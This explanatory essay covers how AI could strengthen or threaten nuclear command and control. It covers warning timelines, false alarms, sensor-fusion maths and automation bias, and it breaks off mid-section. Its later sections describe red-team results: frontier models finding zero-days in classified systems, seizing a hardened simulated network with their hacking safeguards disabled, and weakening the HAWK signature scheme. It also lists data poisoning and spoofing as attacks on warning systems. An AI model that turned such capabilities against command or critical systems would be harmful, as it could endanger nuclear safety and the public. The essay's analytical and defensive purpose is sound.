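# How AI both protects and endangers nuclear command and control

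## What nuclear command and control does, and the two ways it can fail

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communication links that a state uses to watch for nuclear attack and to send its leader's orders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. More is public about the American version than any other. It grew piecemeal from a line of Arctic radars that the United States and Canada built in the 1950s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides it into early-warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts, which together have more than 250 components. Much of the equipment is old, and the Pentagon is replacing it with digital systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites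 an official estimate of $154 billion for upkeep and modernisation from 2025 through 2034.

Artificial intelligence can help this network's defenders sort warning signals, keep communications running and find flaws in their own software. An enemy can use the same abilities to break in, imitate or drown out signals, or mislead decision-makers. How much the help or the threat matters depends on what the network has to do and how fast it has to do it.

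### One warning, thirty minutes

The detailed procedures are secret, so what the public knows comes from handbooks, testimony and former officers. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based intercontinental missiles, gave an unusually exact account in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He described minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. His account is informed but hypothetical, because no such attack has ever happened.

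Within about a minute of launch, infra-red satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust. The data go at once to several headquarters, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and start dialling advisers into a conference. At about the ninth minute, STRATCOM's commander has roughly sixty seconds to brief the president on the threat and the possible responses. Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, ground radars pick up the missiles in flight.

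The radars matter because US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, a rule called dual phenomenology. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) links the Pentagon's guidance on this rule to two false alarms of a Soviet attack at NORAD, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a faulty computer chip in 1980. In Blair's sequence, though, the president hears the options for retaliation before the second kind of sensor reports.

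The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to decide, and needs nobody's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and a war room in the Pentagon turns the decision into a launch order half the length of a tweet. By the twentieth minute the order has gone out to silos, submarines and bombers. It travels by several routes at once, including aircraft with long trailing antennas whose very-low-frequency signals can reach submarines under water. Crews check the order against codes they hold. The land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrive, and nobody can recall them. Submarines begin firing some ten minutes later. Bombers, which a president can recall, take eight hours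 or more.

That leaves around seven minutes for the decision, which fits the estimate of "less than 10 minutes" that the Congressional Research Service attributes to outside analysts. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time of those from Russian territory, which would leave almost no time to decide.

Other nuclear states handle command and control differently. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters. China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia inherited Perimetr, a Soviet system for automated retaliation. A missile fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan may take only minutes to arrive, and a state with a small arsenal may fear losing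 all of it at once. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that some regional powers may therefore change how they control their weapons as a crisis deepens.

### Always and never

Nuclear command and control must meet two demands. Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons will work when the proper authority orders their use, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them by accident, by mistake or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this combination the always/never problem, because the weapons must always work on command and never otherwise.

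Hays defines negative control as a guarantee against the use of nuclear weapons without explicit presidential authorisation, and Cortino and Murphy add accidents. Neither definition covers a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning. The broader sense of the term, which includes mistakes, is more useful for judging attacks that work by deceiving a leader.

The two demands conflict. Permissive action links, the electronic locks that keep most American nuclear weapons from arming until they receive the right code, protect against thieves and rogue crews, and Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process down. But if an attack has cut the communications that carry the code, a loyal crew can't arm the weapon either. Predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, keeps retaliation possible after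 the capital is destroyed, but it multiplies the number of people who could start a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) describes this as a trade-off between readiness and control, and argues that states that delegate early in a crisis make the crisis more dangerous.

Engineers know this problem from other fields. Borja and Ramana quote Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "making the system safer may decrease reliability and enhancing reliability may decrease safety". Some measures improve both. A second, well-authenticated radio link, for example, makes a real order more likely to arrive and a false one harder to pass off as real. But many of the most important choices, such as who holds the codes and how quickly crews must act, involve a trade-off between safety and reliability.

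Human error can also undo negative control even when the system works as designed. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gave no date, and his word is the only evidence for the story.

### Why the minutes matter

The hurry comes from the theory of deterrence. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive a nuclear attack. If each side is sure that the other could deliver one, neither gains much by attacking, so neither has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a confrontation. This condition is called crisis stability. The economist Thomas Schelling described how it can break down through the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side is tempted to strike because it suspects the other is tempted too.

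Missiles that survive an attack cannot be used to retaliate if no order can reach them. An enemy able to cut the command links would threaten the second strike without destroying any warheads, so a suspected weakness in NC3 can unsettle a crisis even when the weapons are safe. AI could also threaten the weapons more directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that AI able to reliably track mobile launchers or submerged submarines would make a state less confident that it could retaliate, and so more tempted to strike early. Shanahan presents this as a scenario, and no such tracking system is on public record.

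A state that fears losing its second strike can adopt launch on warning, which means firing when it detects signs of an incoming attack, before the attack lands. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, calls this option "launch under attack", but Hays uses that term only for waiting until the first detonations before firing. He also describes a third option, riding out the whole attack before responding. The United States deliberately does not say which it would choose. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US forces can fire within minutes of a warning, but that a president is not obliged to use them that way.

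The argument over launch on warning is decades old. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, records that the physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the press. Supporters hold that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot expect to destroy the missiles in their silos. Critics point to the false alarms. If a president had acted on one within the half hour, the result would have been an unintended nuclear war. Supporters reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. That reply is reasonable for malfunctions but weaker against deliberate deception, which would be designed to make the warning look unambiguous.

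### A false alarm and a silence

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he thought a real American attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Messmer credits Petrov with saving the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation.

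Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a website on the Russian arsenal, disputes that last step. In 1983 the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, rather than launch on warning, and at least three more layers of command stood above Petrov's post. By this account, the General Staff would at most have responded to a satellite alarm with a preliminary command that readied the forces. No missile would have been launched until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This version is better informed than the legend, and it makes the episode less of a near miss. The website still gives Petrov credit, because the computer had classified the signal as an attack and its alarm went up the chain automatically, so it took nerve to tell his superiors that the machine was wrong.

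The 1983 alarm was accidental, but someone who deliberately caused a similar one would be attacking negative control. Such an attack would be most likely to succeed against a state that has fewer layers of review and is inclined to launch quickly.

In the American case, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. The missiles made up one-ninth of the land-based force, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010). *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports the Air Force's explanation that a launch control centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine likened the result to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. VICE News later traced the fault to a circuit card that had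 popped loose (*The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*). Officials found no sign of sabotage, though guards needed several hours to inspect every silo.

Most of the public debate concerned positive control, specifically whether the president could have fired those missiles. The Air Force said he could have, through an airborne control centre able to take over from the crews on the ground. Blair thought the worse problem was that the crews had also lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch, as he argued in Time a few weeks later in *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* He called the scenario remote, and Pentagon officials dismissed it, saying there had been no possibility of an accidental launch. But Blair was surely right on the narrower point that crews cannot supervise missiles they cannot contact, so a single loose card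 had weakened both kinds of control.

### Sorting the threats

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, uses the two kinds of control to classify attacks. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, names three threats to positive control:

- left-of-launch cyber attacks, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground
- attacks on nuclear forces by swarms of drones
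- data poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which an AI system learns, so that it later errs

He lists three threats under negative control: false-flag operations (in which an attacker poses as someone else), spoofing (sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real), and AI-assisted "advanced persistent threats" (skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time). The list comes from his discussion of what would happen if a state handed its launch decisions to a machine. He describes his arguments as mostly deductive and does not estimate how likely each threat is.

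Several of the attacks belong under both of Johnson's headings, which work best as a record of each attack's most obvious effect. Poisoned data could cause a warning system to miss a real attack, which harms positive control, or to report one that isn't happening, which harms negative control. An intruder deep in a network might block a genuine order or help a false one get through. Even a drone attack that only threatens to destroy missiles could push a frightened leader into using them early.

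The methods of attack also differ, and include hacking, electronic warfare and deception. Hacking means breaking into a computer system or making its software malfunction. Electronic warfare jams radio and radar signals or transmits false ones. Deception misleads people, for instance with a forged video of a leader or an attack made to look like another country's work. One operation can combine all three.

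"AI", too, covers very different systems. Messmer separates rules-based systems, which always give the same result for the same input, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose reasoning is hard to reconstruct. The simpler neural networks do one job, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images. Large language models work with text and can draft an intelligence summary. The most capable general-purpose systems at any given time are called frontier models, and developers increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks across computer networks with little supervision.

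Shanahan thinks a ban on automated launch is comparatively easy to agree on, and worries more about AI outside the nuclear network, in intelligence and conventional systems whose output reaches a president without any label. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US-Chinese commitment to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, also sees false information entering the intelligence or command system as the main danger.

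## What AI adds to warning, communications and maintenance

Computers have helped the United States watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s. Hays begins this history with SAGE, an air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data. The first missile-warning radars then used automatic signal processing to pick out possible launches from cluttered echoes, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically distinguish a missile's exhaust from other sources of heat. That software was rule-based, whereas many current proposals involve machine learning, the approach behind neural networks, which can handle more and messier data.

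American commanders say they want to use AI. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", though he wanted a human decision to remain in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI at the same time, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reported. It is hard to tell from speeches like these what any particular system does.

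People who follow the programmes describe slower progress. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at a Pentagon more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They gave cybersecurity as their example of continuing nuclear progress.

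Old equipment is one obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, who thought much of the American network was not modern enough to run AI. The workshop also heard that AI already combines data for early warning. Shanahan, however, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. The workshop counted rule-based software as AI, which explains some of the apparent disagreement.

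Outside cybersecurity, the defensive uses fall into five groups. The last column of this table gives the most advanced stage for which there is public evidence.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it should prevent | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensors | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | A single picture of what is flying where | Missing a missile, or counting one as several | Rule-based version deployed; Pentagon seeking bids for a more capable one |
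| Filtering alarms | An object's speed, shape, altitude and heat | A judgement on whether it is a missile | A false alarm that reaches the president | In development by a contractor (2024) |
| Covering for lost sensors | Data from the sensors that still work | Continuous tracking with fewer sources | Blindness after an attack on satellites | Proposed |
| Rerouting communications | The condition of each link | A working path for the message | An order that never arrives | Under study |
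| Predicting faults | Drawings, repair records and parts data | Advance notice of a failing part | A missile or command post out of service | Supply-chain analysis contracted; data tool sought |

### Combining sensors and filtering alarms

Software that combines satellite and radar data has to work out whether a hot spot and a later radar echo come from the same object, and where that object is going. This gets difficult when many objects fly close together, as warheads, decoys and debris do.

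In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose AI for identifying space and missile threats. The office said existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects and keeping their models of a threat up to date, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the project is at a very early stage. It is aimed at missile defence and threats in space, but it matters for nuclear command because the same satellites and radars often serve both.

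Filtering is further along. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In November 2026, Agahi still described the benefits as conditional on the software's success. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered conditions.

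Another proposal is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a library of known ones, which might have helped with the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Agahi also suggests using AI to monitor the sensors for odd patterns that indicate broken equipment, which was the problem at NORAD in 1980. Nobody has publicly shown that such software would have caught either error.

All these tools lack examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from. Satellites have recorded many test launches and space launches, so software can learn what a rocket looks like. But as Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, there is no training data for nuclear war, and simulations can only reproduce what their designers think an attack would look like. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat. The second task depends on political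 and military context that the software may lack.

### What a second sensor is worth

The real rates are secret, but a simple calculation with invented figures shows why false alarms matter so much and why the rule of two independent sources is so valuable.

Suppose one observation period in a million contains an attack, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Over a million periods, it will raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that a given alarm means an attack is 0.99 divided by 1,000.99, or about 0.1%. The sensor is very accurate by ordinary standards, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

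If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, both will detect a real attack 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and both will give a false alarm in only one period in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Responding only when both raise the alarm would therefore mean 0.98 real alarms for every false one, so the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50%.

The same method gives the value of a good filter and the cost of a shared flaw:

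| Arrangement | Real alarms per million periods | False alarms per million periods | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors agree, and filters have removed 90% of each one's false alarms | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 0.98 | 100 | 1% |

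The third row is the best case for AI in early warning. A filter that removed nine in ten false alarms without discarding any real attacks would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about even to nearly certain. The fourth row shows how easily that gain could disappear. If the same learned software interprets both sources required by the rule of dual phenomenology, one mistake in it could make them agree on a false reading, even though the sensors are physically independent. An enemy could cause the same problem deliberately by corrupting the data.

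Requiring both sensors to agree improves negative control but slightly weakens positive control. In this example, the pair misses 2% of attacks, while a single sensor misses 1%.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis made an attack a thousand times more likely, an alarm from a single sensor would be correct about half the time. An officer who considers the political situation before believing a screen is roughly doing this calculation. But this also makes a false alarm most believable in a crisis, when it would do the most harm.

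### Keeping the picture and the links

The United States has relied on a few large, expensive satellites for missile warning. Hays recalls that General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon plans to add many more satellites in several orbits so that an enemy cannot blind the system by destroying a handful. Under the plans Hays describes, AI would divide tracking among the satellites and radars that still worked, and would hand over the tracking of a missile from one to the next without losing it.

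Adding sensors makes it harder to decide which data to trust. The Pentagon certifies the main warning satellites for nuclear use through a formal process to establish that they will work exactly as they should, even under attack. Many of the newer satellites are not certified. Hays asks how much weight their data should carry when an alert from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. He doesn't think anyone has settled how to certify a changing mixture of military and commercial systems, let alone one in which AI combines the data. For warning, certification may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the software.

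Nuclear communications are already quite resilient without AI because a launch order travels by several routes. AI could watch those routes for jamming, false signals or damage and switch traffic to a working one faster than a human operator. Hays cites research by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on software that defends networks without waiting for instructions. The satellites that are expected to take over the most secure military communications in the 2030s will have room for AI to manage traffic later. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also thought AI might help verify who had sent a signal, but none of these examples is a deployed nuclear system.

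The official plans put more emphasis on extra hardware. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command was developing a digital communications network that does not depend on space. He also described new low-frequency receivers and better links for bombers. He mentioned machine learning in connection with detecting intruders and attacks that flood a network with traffic.

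Automatic rerouting mainly serves positive control but could also undermine it. Software that wrongly flagged a good link as compromised might cut off a crew at a critical moment. Hays therefore recommends putting resilience ahead of speed and designing for "graceful degradation", so that one failure does not bring down the rest of the system.

He also sees a use for AI after a nuclear attack has landed, when it could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which American forces had survived. A leader choosing between retaliation and negotiation would badly want that estimate. It would also be the hardest to check, because much of the network would be destroyed and there would be little time to question it.

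### Old missiles and scattered records

Maintenance attracts the least controversy. The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years, and Davis told senators that 98% of the force was still fit for its mission. He also listed 410 active risks from ageing parts that could affect the missiles' availability. Suppliers have stopped making some components, and others now take much longer to obtain. The shortage extends to the command network. The Air Force has been salvaging unused components from a retired NASA Boeing 747 for its four E-4B aircraft, which serve as flying command posts.

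Predictive maintenance uses records of past faults to estimate which part will fail next, so that crews can replace it first. Both *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) and the workshop participants count it among the beneficial uses of AI. Crews have time to check a prediction because they don't have to act on it within minutes, and they eventually learn whether it was right by seeing whether the part fails.

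The Air Force has asked for a more basic tool. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* describes an August 2026 notice seeking an AI agent to draw together information from about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives and shared networks. These systems hold the design drawings and maintenance records for 400 missiles, and earlier attempts to centralise the data failed. The first phase would cover only controlled unclassified information, though secret material could be added later. The notice gives the tool no role in launching or operating missiles.

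The Pentagon has separately awarded a $31 million contract to Air, a company formerly called Govini, for work that includes analysing the missiles' suppliers and supply-chain risks. The missiles' replacement is late, and auditors at the Government Accountability Office think the existing ones could serve until 2050, when the oldest would be nearly 80, but with significant risks.

The low-risk label seems fair for accidental launch but less convincing for espionage, since a single searchable record of everything wrong with the missile force would interest any adversary.

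### Russia and China

Far less is public about other countries. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about China's priorities, but weaker evidence that no nuclear projects exist, because China would have little reason to advertise for bids on a secret programme. The requests show interest in AI for conventional war. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, also cites a 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that documents Chinese work on AI for managing warships.

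Even less is known about Russia. Perimetr shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate part of retaliation, but it predates modern machine learning and does not show what Russia's radars and satellites use now. The workshop participants worried about what states might assume when they know this little. A government that believed its rival had connected warning sensors to an automatic launch system might act on that belief in a crisis, even if it was false.

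### Whether any of this reaches the launch decision

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would reduce mistakes and give leaders longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* argues that software leaves more time for the decision by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data faster. Shanahan accepts that better warning could be stabilising in some circumstances.

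The time AI could save is limited, though, because part of the delay in Blair's timeline comes from waiting for the missiles to come over the horizon and within range of ground radars. Faster analysis might also lead officials to expect a faster decision, as some participants in the 2025 workshop feared. They also noted that governments could create decision time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that nobody had compared those options with AI. The claim that AI would give leaders more time to decide is therefore plausible but untested.

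Singer, by contrast, argues that AI will barely affect the launch decision. He says political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would never let AI make the most important choice of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. He also thinks armed forces have little need for AI in launch decisions. AI helps them find and hit thousands of moving targets, as the United States did in its 2026 war with Iran, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

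This is persuasive about who gives the order, but Shanahan is concerned with what the leader believes when giving it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* notes that he was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is hardly an opponent of military AI. He worries that AI outside the nuclear network can give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them. For example, an image-recognition program might misidentify a vehicle. An analyst could then use a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary could inform a larger assessment of whether an enemy is preparing to strike. When that assessment reaches a president, nobody in the room may know that AI contributed to it.

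In the sensor example, officials who hear that two independent sources agree might reasonably put the chance of an attack at 50%. If both reports had passed through the same flawed software, the true figure could be nearer 1%. The president would still make the decision, as every pledge of human control requires, but would base it on a badly mistaken estimate.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and give too little weight to evidence against it, makes this worse. The workshop participants cited a considerable literature on it, including findings that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. They also warned that people who rely on a system lose the skills they would need if it failed. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. Both conditions are likely in a nuclear alert.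 His argument rests on reasoning, and no public experiment has tested it on real warning crews with real equipment.

The nearest evidence comes from conventional operations. Hays cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when automation leaves too little time for deliberation. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In both cases, the people in charge had the authority to stop the attack.

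Better software could make a rare error harder to catch. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it than Petrov had to doubt his new one, and less practice at doing so. Singer thinks AI will make human miscalculation more likely, so his views and Shanahan's are closer than they first appear. Shanahan wants governments to trace these influences in advance, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the advice.

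## AI that finds software flaws, for defenders and attackers

Cybersecurity was the one nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp still saw advancing at the Pentagon. Defenders and attackers both want AI that finds software flaws. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider get into a system or make it misbehave. A defender has to find such a flaw before repairing it, and may build an exploit, a working means of using the flaw, to prove that it matters. An attacker also finds the flaw and builds an exploit. The defender then writes a repair, known as a patch, while the attacker keeps the exploit secret for later use, perhaps against missiles before launch.

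The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about. Finding them used to take rare specialists. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training could give the model a target in the evening and have a working exploit the next morning. At the time of the announcement, 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

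Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. The National Security Agency (NSA) was one of them, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Axios could not establish how the NSA used the model, though most of the other organisations were scanning their own systems. The agency protects American classified networks and spies on foreign ones, so it had reason to want the model for both jobs.

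### The test on classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Twelve days later an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*).

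Finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it, because the flaw may sit behind other protections or be useless without access that an intruder would not have. However, the official did not rule out that the model had broken in later, and neither account explains what access it had at the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes an exercise in which intelligence agencies ran the model against their own systems, and does not claim that an outsider got in. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, and that social media users soon dropped this context.

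No public account shows that the test included NC3. As IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* points out, nobody has disclosed which systems the model got into, and the government has many classified networks unrelated to nuclear weapons. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. All the public evidence comes from a senator repeating a general's remark and from an anonymous official. Still, that evidence suggests that classified networks contain flaws their owners have missed, and that a frontier model can find some of them quickly.

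### A simulated network with no planted way in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help.

Zero Energy, as AISI calls the network, imitates a fictional company's network for sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests AISI had left a weak route for the models to find, but it left none in this one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and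 left them to work out how, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

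Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But AISI tested only one network, and some of the conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.
- Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
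- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.
- The network was small, and one standard Windows protection was off.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likens the extra access to a foothold an attacker has already gained. The next version of the test will separate breaking in from moving around once inside.

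For nuclear command, the test's biggest gap is probably that the network had no defenders. An intruder who must stay hidden cannot experiment as freely as one nobody is watching, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage. Zorz also notes that the network had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. This may make it slightly more like a closed military system. AISI calls the results a floor, since a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them.

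These models still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels and also none of the elite challenges. The ratings are evidently a rough guide, since the newer model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Specialised nuclear equipment might be as difficult as the elite targets, or it might be old and full of simple mistakes, and no public test has established which.

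OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy supports the rating on that ground. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. That second ability would matter more to nuclear command, but a simulated company network cannot demonstrate it.

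### What the attack on HAWK means for military codes

Most flaws that hackers use are programmers' errors. But in July 2026 Anthropic reported a weakness in the mathematics of a security scheme, which careful programming would not have prevented.

The scheme, HAWK, produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Leiden University, the home institution of some of the designers, calls it experimental in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Outside experts had examined HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a much better attack in about 60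 hours for roughly $100,000.

The attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering the secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) found it concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than the human experts had.

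The attack does not break any military code known to the public. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the method does not work on the other candidate schemes. Anthropic also reported a faster attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher used almost everywhere, but it works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even then, an attacker would need an impossibly large number of specially chosen messages.

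Governments do not publish full details of the cryptography that protects nuclear orders, so further conclusions must come from general principles. Cryptography Engineering expects symmetric ciphers, in which sender and receiver share a secret key, to hold up well against AI because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. It is less sure of public-key schemes, including digital signatures, because they rest on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied to rule out better attacks.

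A broken signature scheme would threaten negative control more than secrecy. If a command network used signatures to check messages or software updates, an enemy who could forge signatures might pass off a false message or update as real. The codes that American launch crews hold in advance are a shared secret, so they should be less exposed to a mathematical discovery of this kind. Even in cryptography, ordinary programming errors may be the more immediate worry. Before it attacked HAWK, Mythos had found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption.

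HAWK's reviewers were lucky that the weakness came to light before anyone depended on the scheme. When a flaw is found in equipment already in service, defenders have to fix it before attackers exploit it.

### The repair race

Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. The system is exposed from the day the attackers have a working exploit until the defenders install a repair. The figures here are invented to illustrate how faster work on both sides can leave the defenders worse off.

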